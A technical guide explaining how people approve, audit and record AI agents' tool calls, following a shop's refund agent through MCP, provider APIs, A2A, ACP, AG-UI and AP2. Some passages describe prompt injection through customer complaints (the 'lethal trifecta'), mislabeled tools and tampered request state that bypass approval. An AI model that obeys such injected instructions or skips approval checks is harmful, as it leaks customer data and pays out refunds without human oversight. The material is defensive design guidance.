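| Which task did the call belong to? | Optional | The trace identifier, or a handle among the arguments |
| Which model requested the call? | Absent | The host's own record, or a custom `_meta` field |
| When did it happen? | Absent | The time on each program's clock |
| Who approved it? | Absent | The host's record of the decision and the person who made it |
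| Did anyone alter the record? | Absent | Protection that the builder adds to the log |

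## How does the Model Context Protocol let a person approve a tool call?

MCP's messages have no field for an approval, but the host can prompt a person for approval before it sends a call, and the server can do so after it receives the call. In the shop, an employee would see either a dialog from the support application itself or a question that the refund server sends back through that application.

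An approval prompt from the host can catch different mistakes than one from the server, because the host has the conversation and the server has the shop's records. Only the host can prompt the user before the arguments leave the application. If a model puts a customer's address into a call to another company's server, that server receives the address before it can request approval.

### Asking in the host

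The rules for the host are all recommendations. There SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny tool calls. The Model Context Protocol's page on tools also says that applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use, show when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. Clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, so that someone can notice data going where it shouldn't.

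These recommendations leave a lot for the builder to decide. One passage recommends prompts "for operations", while another recommends them for "sensitive operations", which it doesn't define. A builder who follows the second passage could decide that refunds under 50.00 don't need a prompt. Letting a person deny a call is also a weaker safeguard than asking them before each call. A host that displays every refund for five seconds beside a "Stop" button arguably lets an employee deny it, even if the employee is looking at another window.

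### Tool annotations

Tool annotations are meant to help a host determine when to prompt for approval, so that it doesn't have to do so for harmless lookups. Besides a display title, there are four annotations, and a server's author can set each to true or false.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | Skip the prompt if true |
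| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | true | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with things outside a closed system? | true | Check the output for hostile content if true |

By default, a host should assume that a tool without annotations changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. According to a March 2026 blog post by the Model Context Protocol project, many servers provide no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

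The relevant part of the refund tool's definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "annotations": {
    "title": "Refund an order",
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

If the tool for looking up orders has `readOnlyHint` set to true, the host can run lookups without a dialog and show one for each refund. But the refund tool's author could correctly set `destructiveHint` to false, because a refund adds a payment and deletes nothing. A host that prompted only for destructive tools would then pay refunds without anyone's approval. It is safer to prompt for every tool that a trusted server hasn't labelled read-only.

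The labels also describe the tool rather than the individual call, so a refund of 2.00 has the same label as one of 1,800.00. To treat them differently, a host needs its own rule about amounts.

### What is an untrusted label worth?

A server can annotate a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. MCP lets each client decide which servers to trust, and the March post reports that most clients trust any server the user has installed.

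When Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal, he thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client would do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the discussion, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the title. The project compromised by calling all annotations "hints", requiring clients to distrust them by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

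According to the March post, labels can inform a decision, but a builder who needs a guarantee must use something that enforces it, such as network controls or a sandbox. The Model Context Protocol project advises clients to treat labels from untrusted servers as informational. It also says that a policy engine, a program that applies a company's rules to each call, can use imperfect labels if it checks them against other evidence.

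Letting an untrusted label remove a prompt would contradict that advice, but letting one add a prompt does little harm. If an unknown server labels its tool destructive, the worst outcome is an unnecessary dialog. The post seems too relaxed about titles, arguing that a false title does no worse than give the user a bad display name. The employee relies heavily on that name in an approval dialog, and if a malicious server gives the title "View order" to a tool that deletes orders, she may well approve a deletion. Hosmer's stricter position makes more sense for titles.

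Even when every tool is labeled accurately, the labels can miss a risk that comes from combining tools. The post cites a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent can read private data, encounters content from strangers and can send messages out. The shop's agent has all three if it can look up orders, read customers' complaints and send email. A complaint could contain an instruction to email another customer's address to a stranger, and the model might follow it. Looking up an order is harmless in itself, so the host would have to consider what else the agent has read and can do. For example, it could require approval for every email once the agent has read a customer's message.

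Several proposals would give hosts more information. The March post listed five, including SEP-1913, in which authors from GitHub and OpenAI propose trust and sensitivity labels after finding gaps in production. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* then set up an interest group in April 2026. Its agenda includes SEP-1913, the broader label set of SEP-1984, and SEP-1862, which concerns preflight checks that a client makes with the server before the actual call. In principle, such a check could let a server flag a refund of 1,800.00 but not one of 2.00. In July the charter still listed all three as drafts, and the July revision's changelog contains no new annotations. The group can only make recommendations, so each proposal would still have to go through MCP's normal proposal process.

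### Asking from the server

*Elicitation* is the MCP feature that lets a server ask the user a question through the client. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* defines two modes. In *form mode*, the client displays a short form and returns the answers to the server. In *URL mode*, the client asks the user for permission to open a web page, and whatever the user does there bypasses the client.

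A form can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no fields and choices from a list, but no nested structures. The server MUST NOT use it to request passwords or other secrets that authorize transactions, so if the shop wants employees to confirm refunds with a personal PIN, it has to use URL mode. The client MUST show which server sent the request, let the user review the answers before sending them, and offer clear ways to decline or cancel.

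The response contains one of three actions:

- `accept` means that the user submitted the form or, in URL mode, agreed to open the page.
- `decline` means that the user explicitly refused.
- `cancel` means that the user dismissed the question without choosing, for instance by closing the dialog. A browser that fails to load also counts.

MCP suggests that a server might offer alternatives after a `decline` and, after a `cancel`, ask again later. Neither response authorizes a refund. The difference still matters in a log because declining is a decision, whereas an employee who cancelled may not have read the question.

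In form mode, a client can return `accept` even if the person hasn't approved the tool call. If the form has a checkbox labelled "Approve this refund", an employee can leave it empty and click "Submit", and the client will return `accept` with the value `false`. The server has to check both the `accept` and the checkbox value. It also shouldn't set the checkbox to `true` by default, since clients that support default values SHOULD fill them in, and the employee would see a ticked box.

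In URL mode, `accept` means only that the employee agreed to open the page. She may close it without approving the refund, so a log that counts every `accept` as an approval can include refunds that nobody approved. The client receives no report of what she did on the page, so it repeats the call, and the server returns either the final result or another request. The November 2025 revision had a notification that told the client when the user had finished, but it was removed from the protocol in July 2026.

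URL mode takes more work to build, but it lets the shop control what the employee sees. The page can show the order history and a photograph of the broken cup. The client MUST show the full address before opening the page, and MUST open it in a way that prevents the client and the model from reading it.

A server may ask the user a question only in the modes the client has declared. The refund request shown earlier contained `"elicitation": {}`, which declares only form mode. If a client declares nothing, the server can't ask at all, and the builder has to choose between refusing the refund and paying it without asking. The design guide *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) recommends a clean refusal whenever a destructive operation depends on a question the client can't handle.

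### The refund in two calls

Until July 2026, a server put a question to the user, which the protocol calls elicitation, by sending the client a separate request while the original call waited. The answer had to reach the same copy of the server that was waiting, which is awkward for a service that runs many interchangeable copies. In the Model Context Protocol's release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says this made elicitation hard for Supabase's server to support. He says the new design lets its tools ask the user to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before they act.

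The new design is the *multi round-trip request*. The server ends the first call with a question, and the client makes the call again with the answer. For the refund, the client first sends the `tools/call` message shown earlier, with the `id` 7, for 180.00 on order A-1041. The server checks the order and responds:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
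    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_refund": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Refund 180.00 on order A-1041? The customer paid 180.00.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "approve": {
                "type": "boolean",
                "title": "Approve this refund",
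                "default": false
              }
            },
            "required": ["approve"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.Zk3uQ0x8..."
  }
}
```

No money has moved, and the server doesn't have to store anything. It can put whatever it needs to continue into `requestState`, a string that the client must return unchanged and must not try to read.

The host displays the question. The employee ticks the box and submits the form, and the client sends a second call. This example leaves out the required `_meta` block:

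```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1041",
      "amount": 180.00
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_refund": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "approve": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.Zk3uQ0x8..."
  }
}
```

The server checks the returned state and the answer, instructs the payment service, and responds with a `complete` result that reports the refund. If the employee had declined, the client would have sent the same call with `decline`, and the server would have returned a result without paying.

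In this design, an action that needs approval doesn't go ahead if no one answers. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* states that a server MUST NOT assume that the client will answer or come back. If an employee goes to lunch before approving a payment and the client never repeats the call, the shop doesn't pay.

The protocol lets a server respond to each new attempt at a tool call with another question, and it sets no limit on the number of rounds. A badly written or malicious server could keep asking until a tired employee agrees. The client in MCP's Python library gives up after ten rounds by default, but a host could reasonably stop after the first refusal.

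### Why the server can't trust its own note

The server wrote the `requestState` string, but the client has held it since and could have changed it, so the server MUST treat it as if an attacker controlled it.

Körbächer gives the example of a tool that deletes files. The server's state records that the operation is at step 1, waiting for confirmation, and lists three files. The client returns a state with the step changed to 2 and a system file listed instead. A server that accepts this state without checking it will skip the confirmation and delete the wrong file. The same attack would work on a refund server whose state contained the amount and a note that someone had approved it. Encoding the state in Base64 wouldn't prevent this.

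If the state affects authorization, access to resources or business logic, the server MUST protect it against changes and reject any state that fails the check. It can attach a code that only someone with a secret key can compute (an HMAC), or use a form of encryption that also detects tampering (AEAD). The server SHOULD also put three things inside the protected state and check them when the state comes back:

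- The signed-in user, so that one employee's client can't use a state issued to another employee.
- A short expiry time, so that a state from the morning doesn't work in the evening.
- An identifier for the original request, such as the method's name and a *digest* of the important arguments. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes when the data changes, so a state issued for 180.00 fails if the client attaches it to a call for 1,800.00.

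These checks don't stop a client from using the same state more than once. If the client sends request 8 twice before the state expires, the user, time and arguments pass the checks both times. A server that needs to accept a state at most once MUST enforce this itself. Körbächer suggests putting a unique identifier in the state and having the server record its use. The server then has to store something after all, but only for operations where a repeat does harm, such as refunds.

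MCP's Python library handles much of this. According to *Multi-round-trip requests*, a page of the library's documentation, the standard server encrypts the state by default and ties it to the method, tool, arguments and signed-in user. The state expires after 600 seconds unless the builder changes the limit. When the library manages the questions, it also ties each answer to the exact wording the client received and asks again if the wording has changed. A refund question that includes a live exchange rate would therefore be treated as new in every round, and the call would fail when the client reached its round limit.

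The defaults have gaps that a builder could easily overlook:

- The encryption key belongs to a single running process. If the shop runs three copies of the server without giving them a shared key, an approval that reaches a different copy fails, and the employee has to start again.
- The check on the user works only if the library knows who the user is. If the support application uses one access token for all employees, they all count as the same user.
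- The library's low-level server leaves the state unprotected until the builder adds the protection.

The documentation's example for the low-level server has another pitfall. It asks which region a new database should be in, but its handler looks only for an answer in the request. It would therefore accept an answer that a client included in its very first call, before the server had asked. This is harmless for choosing a region, but if a builder copied the pattern to confirm refunds, any client could skip the confirmation unless the server also required a valid state showing that it had asked the question.

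### What an "accept" doesn't prove

A protected state proves that the server issued a question, but not that a person answered it. The example client in the Python documentation answers elicitations with a one-line function that returns `accept` and the region `eu-west-1` without showing anything to anyone. The Model Context Protocol's TypeScript documentation describes `result.action` as a record of what the end user did, but the value comes from the client's handler, which in the examples stands in for a real user interface.

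A host that answered refund questions this way would probably break the rule that users must be able to review their responses. The server couldn't detect this, because it would receive the same message after a careful decision.

The response doesn't identify the approver either. It contains an action and, in form mode, the contents of the form. The server could add a field for the employee's name, but anyone can type any name into it, and servers MUST NOT rely on identification from the client without verifying it. In form mode, the best evidence of who approved the call is the account behind the access token, which has the weaknesses already described.

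URL mode can provide much better evidence, because the shop's page can require the employee to log in and can record her decision directly. The server MUST verify who opens the page and ensure that the person who started the request also completes it. In MCP's example of an attack, Alice starts a request to connect an outside account and tricks another user, Bob, into opening the link. Bob believes that he is connecting his own account, but the server gives Alice access to it.

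That rule is meant for connecting accounts, but it also suits refunds. Without it, a dishonest employee could start a refund to a friend and send the link to a busy colleague. Applied strictly, the rule also prevents the shop from using the link to get a supervisor's approval. Elicitation treats the person using the client as the one who should decide. If the shop wants a second person to approve large refunds, its server has to contact that person through another system.

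The server can't tell from a request whether the host has already asked someone for approval. The shop could add its own `_meta` field with the name of the employee who approved the refund in the host's dialog. The server would have to rely on the host's claim, which may be enough if the shop runs both programs. Without such an arrangement, if the host and server both require approval, the employee will have to approve the same refund twice.

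### Approvals that take hours

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of 900.00 at 22:40, but the shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above 500.00 and the supervisor doesn't start work until nine the next morning. An ordinary multi round-trip request works poorly here because its state should expire soon and the client has to keep track of the call and repeat it.

The *tasks* extension, an optional addition to MCP, is meant for such delays. Its overview, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, lists human approvals among its uses. The server responds to the refund call with a task that the client can ask about later:

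```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "5f0c1b7e-2d94-4c1a-9e37-8a6b40d2f913",
    "status": "working",
    "statusMessage": "Waiting for a supervisor",
    "createdAt": "2026-10-05T22:40:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-10-05T22:40:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 43200000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 60000
  }
}
```

`ttlMs` sets the task's lifetime to twelve hours, and `pollIntervalMs` sets a suggested interval of one minute between the client's checks with `tasks/get`. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension specification requires the server to store the task before sending this response and recommends that clients store the task's identifier. The wait can then survive a lost connection or a client restart.

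The server can contact the supervisor through the shop's own system and leave the task at `working` until she decides. Or it can change the status to `input_required` and attach an elicitation. The client shows the elicitation to its own user when it next checks the task, then returns the answer with `tasks/update` instead of repeating `refund_order`. This removes one source of duplicate refunds, since the server SHOULD ignore a second answer to a question that already has one.

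A task makes the wait for an answer more reliable, but it adds no evidence that a person gave the answer, since a client can still answer from code. Hosts MUST apply the same trust rules to a question in a task as to any other elicitation, and the specification notes that a task "is not a higher-trust channel".

If the supervisor approves the refund and changes her mind a minute later, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel the task but doesn't have to stop the work. A refusal can look like a success, as with an ordinary call. The status `failed` is reserved for protocol errors, so if the server reports the supervisor's refusal as an error result, the task ends as `completed`.

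The shop also cannot use stored tasks as its record of approvals, because the server may delete a task once its lifetime has passed. The shop has to copy the decision into its own log before then. It should be careful with the task's identifier, because some servers let anyone who has it read or update the task. Over HTTP, the client MUST put the identifier in the `Mcp-Name` header of each later request about the task, and gateways often log that header.

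Both sides have to support the extension, and according to the overview, support varies between hosts. A server MUST NOT return a task to a client that hasn't declared support. With such a client, the shop's server would have to refuse the refund of 900.00 at 22:40, and someone would have to request it again in the morning.

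## What do model APIs and other agent protocols provide?

So far the shop has run its own host, so its software could stop each refund before sending the call. But a model provider can run the host instead, with the provider's servers connecting to the MCP server, running the tool and returning the result. Whether the shop can refuse a refund then depends on which of the provider's interfaces it uses. Some wait for approval by default, and others report the refund only after it has happened.

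### Plain function calling

In plain function calling, no function runs until the developer's code runs it. In OpenAI's Responses API, its main interface for developers, the model's request for a refund looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_8f2a",
  "name": "refund_order",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\":\"A-1041\",\"amount\":180.00}"
}
```

Anthropic's API works the same way. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the response stops with the reason `tool_use` and contains a `tool_use` block for each call. Google's Gemini API returns a `functionCall` with a name and arguments. With all three APIs, the shop's code can log the request, show it to an employee next to the customer's complaint, or send back a refusal instead of a result.

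The code has to ask for approval of every call, because a single response can contain several. A program that asks only once per response could show an employee one refund and then pay three. Developers who use OpenAI's API can set `parallel_tool_calls` to false, which limits the model to one call at a time. They can also turn on strict mode, which makes the arguments fit the function's schema. Strict mode can prevent the model from writing an amount in words, but it doesn't check whether the amount is too high.

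OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the customer opened the chat from the page for order A-1041, the shop can offer the model a refund function that takes no order number and add the number in code. The model then can't refund the wrong order, but its request no longer shows which order the refund is for, so the shop has to add the number to its log and to the approval dialog.

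Convenience features can remove the pause between the model's request and the function's execution. Google's Python library automatically runs ordinary Python functions that a developer passes in as tools, unless the developer turns this off. Anthropic's libraries include a "tool runner" that does the same. A developer who uses either has to put the approval step inside the function, because the surrounding code may not see the call until the function has run.

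### Tools that the provider runs

When the provider runs a tool, the developer usually learns of the call from the provider's response. For Claude's web search, for example, Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a `server_tool_use` block that appears in the response when the tool runs and contains the search query. If the model has put a customer's address into the query, the shop can see it in the block but can't stop the search. It can only decide beforehand whether to give the model web search.

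This is tolerable for searches, but providers also connect to MCP servers that other companies run, and those servers may offer tools that spend money. Anthropic's *MCP connector* lets a developer attach such a server to an ordinary request without writing an MCP client. The response contains an `mcp_tool_use` block with the arguments and an `mcp_tool_result` block with the outcome. The connector's documented settings let a developer enable or disable each tool, but not hold a call for approval.

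The refund server can't ask for confirmation either, because the connector supports only MCP's tool calls, not elicitation. A server that requires confirmation would therefore have to reject the refund.

Anthropic recommends that developers disable tools that make changes if they want a person to confirm those changes. The shop could disable `refund_order` in the connector and offer the model a plain function for refunds instead. It should check the spelling, because the connector returns no error when a developer disables a tool that the server doesn't have. If the shop disabled `refund_orders` by mistake, the real refund tool would stay enabled. It is safer to disable every tool by default and enable tools by name, since a misspelled name then leaves the intended tool disabled.

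Since September 2026, a beta version of the connector has also been able to record the list of tools a server offered and reuse it in later requests. This gives an auditor the tool descriptions the model had when it requested a refund. It doesn't prevent changes to the tools' code, so a server can change what `refund_order` does without changing its description.

### OpenAI's approval items

OpenAI's Responses API can also connect to remote MCP servers, and OpenAI requests the developer's approval by default before it shares data with one. Instead of calling the refund server, the API returns an *approval request*:

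```json
{
  "type": "mcp_approval_request",
  "id": "mcpr_51c0",
  "server_label": "shop_refunds",
  "name": "refund_order",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\":\"A-1041\",\"amount\":180.00}"
}
```

These five fields are the ones listed in the documentation of ExOpenAI, an independent client library. The shop's application can show them to an employee, and then sends a new request that contains her answer:

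```json
{
  "type": "mcp_approval_response",
  "approval_request_id": "mcpr_51c0",
  "approve": true
}
```

OpenAI then calls the server and returns an `mcp_call` item with the arguments, the output and any error. Each approval covers one call, so a second refund needs a second approval.

This is more than MCP itself provides. The request has a standard form and contains the exact arguments, and the answer refers to it by `id`. But the answer comes from the shop's application, and nothing in the example above identifies the employee or shows that an employee was involved. OpenAI's agent library lets a developer supply a function, which OpenAI's *Human in the loop* calls `onApproval`, that makes the decision in code.

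The default is also easy to turn off by accident. A developer can set `require_approval` to `"never"` for a whole server, or list individual tools that don't need approval. OpenAI's guide recommends approvals when sharing sensitive data. Its first example uses `"never"`, which is sensible because the example connects to a public server that only searches documentation. But a developer who copies the example and swaps in the refund server's address will turn off approval for refunds.

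OpenAI's newer managed service, the Agents API, handles MCP differently. According to OpenAI's *MCP connections*, the service finds the tools, calls the server and returns the results to the agent, so the developer's application "does not need to handle each call." The developer can limit the agent to certain tools with `allowed_tools`. If that setting is null, the agent can use every tool on the server.

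OpenAI lists only two reasons for an Agents API session to pause for the application: the agent has requested a plain function, or an environment needs connecting. It does not list approval of an MCP call. A shop that moved from the Responses API to the Agents API with the same refund server could therefore lose its approval step without changing the server.

The shop can restore the step by offering refunds as a plain function, which runs only when the shop's code executes it. For functions with side effects, OpenAI's *Functions* recommends that the application store each result under the session, turn and call identifiers. If the application isn't sure whether a function ran, it should check the outcome before running it again. For example, if the shop's application crashes just after issuing a refund, it can look up the refund and report it instead of issuing it twice.

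### Anthropic's permission policies

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the approval items is in Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent's session. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings, which a developer can apply to a group of tools or to a single one:

- `always_allow` runs the tool without asking.
- `always_ask` pauses the session until the developer's application allows or denies the call.
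- `auto` has Anthropic's servers evaluate each call, and then run it, deny it or pause for approval.

Tools from MCP servers default to `always_ask`, so a tool the server adds later doesn't run without approval. Anthropic's own agent tools default to `always_allow`, even though they include one that runs commands on a computer.

Under `always_ask`, the refund appears as an event with its arguments and the result of the permission check. This example leaves out some fields:

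```json
{
  "type": "agent.mcp_tool_use",
  "id": "sevt_01refund",
  "name": "refund_order",
  "input": { "order_id": "A-1041", "amount": 180.00 },
  "evaluated_permission": "ask",
  "evaluation": { "type": "always_ask" },
  "processed_at": "2026-10-05T14:02:11Z"
}
```

An employee who notices that only one cup out of six was broken can refuse, and the application passes on her reason:

```json
{
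  "type": "user.tool_confirmation",
  "tool_use_id": "sevt_01refund",
  "result": "deny",
  "deny_message": "Only one cup was broken. Refund 30.00."
}
```

The agent receives the message and can request the smaller refund, which needs its own approval. The session normally waits for as long as it takes, which suits the supervisor who starts work at nine the next morning. (A call from a *workflow run* waits only as long as that run lasts.)

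This is one of the better records a model provider offers an auditor. It has the time, the arguments, the policy and the decision. An auditor needs both events because "ask" in the first means only that the service requested a decision. Anthropic's examples, like OpenAI's, don't include the employee's name, so the shop has to record it separately.

The `auto` setting reduces the number of prompts but is a poor fit for the refund agent. Anthropic's servers consider the developer's wishes when they evaluate a call, and they treat every message sent to the agent as expressing those wishes. Because the shop passes on its customers' messages, a customer who writes "refund the full order now" could help get the refund allowed. Anthropic warns about this case and recommends `always_ask` for any tool that the end user shouldn't be able to run without review. When the servers refuse a call as high-risk,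 the application can't override them, and the event contains a reason code that developers can keep for audits.

None of this applies to custom tools, which the developer's application runs. For those, the developer has to build the approval step, as with plain function calling.

### Google's equivalents

Google's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's approval request is in its Agent Development Kit, a framework that developers run themselves. A developer can mark a tool as requiring confirmation, and the framework pauses before running it. The Gemini API began connecting to remote MCP servers in December 2025, through a beta service called the Interactions API. At launch, developers could restrict which tools a model used through this connection, but it had no equivalent approval request. A shop that wanted approval for refunds through Gemini would have had to use plain function calling or the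 Agent Development Kit.

### What the providers keep

The providers store some of this activity by default, mostly so that a developer can continue a conversation without sending it all again.

| Service | What it stores by default | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Responses API | Responses, including MCP calls | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI's Agents API | The state of the session | Until someone deletes it |
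| Anthropic's MCP connector | Tool definitions and results | Anthropic's standard retention period |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Google's Interactions API, as launched | Interactions | 55 days for paying customers, 1 day for others |

OpenAI also keeps logs for detecting abuse, normally for up to 30 days, but these serve OpenAI's purposes rather than the developer's.

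OpenAI's thirty-day retention period is too short for many disputes. If a customer's bank questions a refund after six weeks, OpenAI's copy of the response may be gone. The EU's AI Act sets a period of six months for high-risk systems. The records that are kept longer can still be lost, because anyone who can delete a session can delete the evidence in it.

OpenAI doesn't store responses for customers it has approved for *zero data retention*, even if a request specifies storage. This arrangement doesn't cover OpenAI's *Agents API*. Anthropic's zero data retention excludes its MCP connector, and also Managed Agents unless the customer hosts them.

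The two companies' approaches to data retention are diverging. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a way to monitor for misuse while keeping zero retention for eligible business customers. Anthropic requires logs because it considers them essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. With either provider, the shop should copy each call and decision into its own records the same day. The operator of a remote MCP server may also keep a copy under its own rules.

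### Four protocols for other connections

Besides MCP, other protocols connect agents to each other, to code editors, to web pages and to payment systems. The four below appeared in 2025 and have developed quickly. The messages described here come from their 2025 versions, so builders should check the names against the current specifications.

#### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets one agent give a task to another. The shop's agent might ask a supplier's agent to send a replacement cup. The supplier's agent creates a task and reports its state, such as `working`, `completed` or `failed`. Two states can stop the work for a decision. In `auth-required`, the agent needs further credentials or permission, which the shop's side normally obtains outside the protocol. In `input-required`, it needs an answer:

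```json
{
  "kind": "task",
  "id": "task-83",
  "contextId": "case-5521",
  "status": {
    "state": "input-required",
    "message": {
      "kind": "message",
      "role": "agent",
      "messageId": "msg-2",
      "parts": [
        {
          "kind": "text",
          "text": "Send one replacement cup for 22.00?"
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The shop answers with an ordinary message that refers to the task. A2A has no field for "allowed" or "refused", and the task would be in the same state if the question were about the cup's color. A program in the shop therefore can't determine from the state alone that the answer will commit the shop to paying 22.00.

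The shop also can't see how the supplier's agent does the work, because A2A is designed to let agents from different companies cooperate without revealing their internal reasoning or tools. If the supplier's agent charges the shop's account before it asks the question, A2A doesn't require the agent to report that call. The shop can log the task, its history and its results, but it depends on the supplier for a record of the tool calls.

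#### Agent Client Protocol

The Agent Client Protocol, begun by the makers of the Zed editor, connects code editors to coding agents. Here the agent runs the tools and the editor talks to the user. Suppose one of the shop's developers has an agent repair the refund server, and the agent wants to change the live database. It can send the editor a permission request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
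  "method": "session/request_permission",
  "params": {
    "sessionId": "sess_19",
    "toolCall": {
      "toolCallId": "call_7",
      "title": "Update the refunds table",
      "kind": "execute",
      "rawInput": { "command": "python migrate.py --live" }
    },
    "options": [
      { "optionId": "a", "name": "Allow once", "kind": "allow_once" },
      { "optionId": "b", "name": "Always allow", "kind": "allow_always" },
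      { "optionId": "c", "name": "Reject", "kind": "reject_once" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The editor returns the option that the developer chose, or reports that she cancelled. There is also a fourth kind of option, `reject_always`.

Of the four protocols, this one has the clearest approval message for ordinary tool calls, but it leaves several decisions to the builder. The agent may ask for permission but doesn't have to. The `rawInput` field, which holds the exact command, is optional, so an agent can ask a developer to approve a call while showing only its title, such as "Update the refunds table". The editor may also answer permission requests automatically, according to the user's settings.

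Permission options that apply to future calls, such as "always allow", are the hardest to interpret afterwards. "Always allow" could cover only the exact command, every Python script or every command in the session. The protocol doesn't define which, so the agent decides what to remember. If the agent later runs `migrate.py` on the wrong database, a log that records only `allow_always` can't show whether the developer's approval covered that run.

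#### AG-UI

CopilotKit's AG-UI protocol sends events from an agent to a web page or app so that the user can watch the agent work. For each tool call, `TOOL_CALL_START` gives the tool's name, one or more `TOOL_CALL_ARGS` events carry the arguments in pieces, and `TOOL_CALL_END` marks the arguments as complete. A `TOOL_CALL_RESULT` event can follow with the outcome.

The arguments arrive in pieces, so a page could briefly show a refund of 18 before the full amount, 180.00, appears. A page that asks for approval should wait for `TOOL_CALL_END`.

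A page that can see a call may also be unable to stop it. If the tool runs on the agent's side, the agent can issue the refund while the page is still displaying the event. The page controls only the tools it runs itself. It can give the agent a `refund_order` tool, receive the call, ask an employee to approve it, and return either a result or a refusal. This is the same arrangement as plain function calling, with the web page in place of the developer's server. A 2025 draft proposed a standard way for an agent to stop and wait for a person, which would also cover tools on the agent's side.

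#### Agent Payments Protocol

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies. It uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what a buyer has authorized. To sign a statement, the buyer's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed the text and that the text hasn't changed since.

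Suppose a customer has her own shopping agent and asks it for six new cups. The agent finds a set for 180.00. If she is present, the purchase goes roughly as follows:

1. The shop puts the items, the price and the delivery terms into a cart and signs it, which commits the shop to the offer.
2. The customer's device shows her the cart. She unlocks her key, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs. The signed cart is the *Cart Mandate*.
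3. A *Payment Mandate* goes to the card network and her bank. It links the payment to the purchase, and tells them that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

If she wants the agent to buy the cups later without her, she signs an *Intent Mandate* in advance. It describes what she wants and can restrict the shops or products and set an expiry date. A shop that finds the description too vague can require her to confirm the cart.

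### How they compare with MCP

In the following table, "required" means the protocol's normal procedure includes the item, "optional" means the protocol defines it but builders can leave it out, and "absent" means the protocol doesn't define it. The first row is about the user-facing application, which doesn't necessarily show the user what it receives.

| Question | MCP | A2A | Agent Client Protocol | AG-UI | AP2 |
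|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a call visible to the user's application before it runs? | Required, since the host sends it | Absent for the other agent's tools | Optional | Optional | Required for the payment only |
| Is there a standard approval message? | Absent, but a server can ask a general question | Absent, but an agent can ask a general question | Optional | Absent | Required, as a mandate |
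| Does the approval name the exact arguments? | Absent | Absent | Optional | Absent | Required for a cart; an Intent Mandate sets limits |
| Does someone sign the approval? | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Is there a standard record? | Absent | Optional, as the task's history | Optional, as a session that the editor can reload | Absent, but an application can save the events | Required, as the mandates themselves |

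The two "optional" records in the last row help people to continue their work, and neither protocol protects them against later changes.

### Why signed mandates go furthest, and what they cost

In the other systems, an approval is only as trustworthy as the program that reports it, so the customer's bank would have to rely on the shop's claim that someone agreed to a payment.

The bank or an arbitrator can check the signature on a Cart Mandate without trusting the shopping agent or the shop. If someone changes 180.00 to 1,800.00 after the customer has signed, the check fails. The mandate is also part of the transaction, so a shop that follows the protocol has it before taking the money. By contrast, a program that writes its own log could make a payment without logging it.

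Malicious software on the customer's device could still show her one cart and have her sign another, so the protocol depends on a device and display she can trust. An Intent Mandate proves less than a signed cart. If she signed "six blue cups for under 200.00" and the agent bought six turquoise ones, everyone could verify what she signed and still disagree about whether she authorized the purchase.

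The proof takes a lot of work to set up. Someone has to issue each key and link it to a person, because a valid signature from an unknown key doesn't show who approved the purchase. When a customer loses her phone, someone has to cancel the old key and make sure shops and banks stop accepting it. The shop, the customer's agent and the companies that process the payment also have to support the protocol.

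Customers must unlock a key to sign, which takes a few seconds. That is reasonable for a purchase of 180.00 but would quickly become a nuisance if an agent needed a signature for each of forty small actions. An Intent Mandate avoids those extra steps, but the customer no longer approves the exact cart.

AP2's mandates also cover only purchases, while the shop's agent mostly issues refunds, looks up orders and sends email. To get similar proof for a refund, the shop would have to give its employees signing keys, define what a signed refund approval contains, and program the refund server to reject any call without one.

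## How do traces follow a tool call, and what can monitoring find in them?

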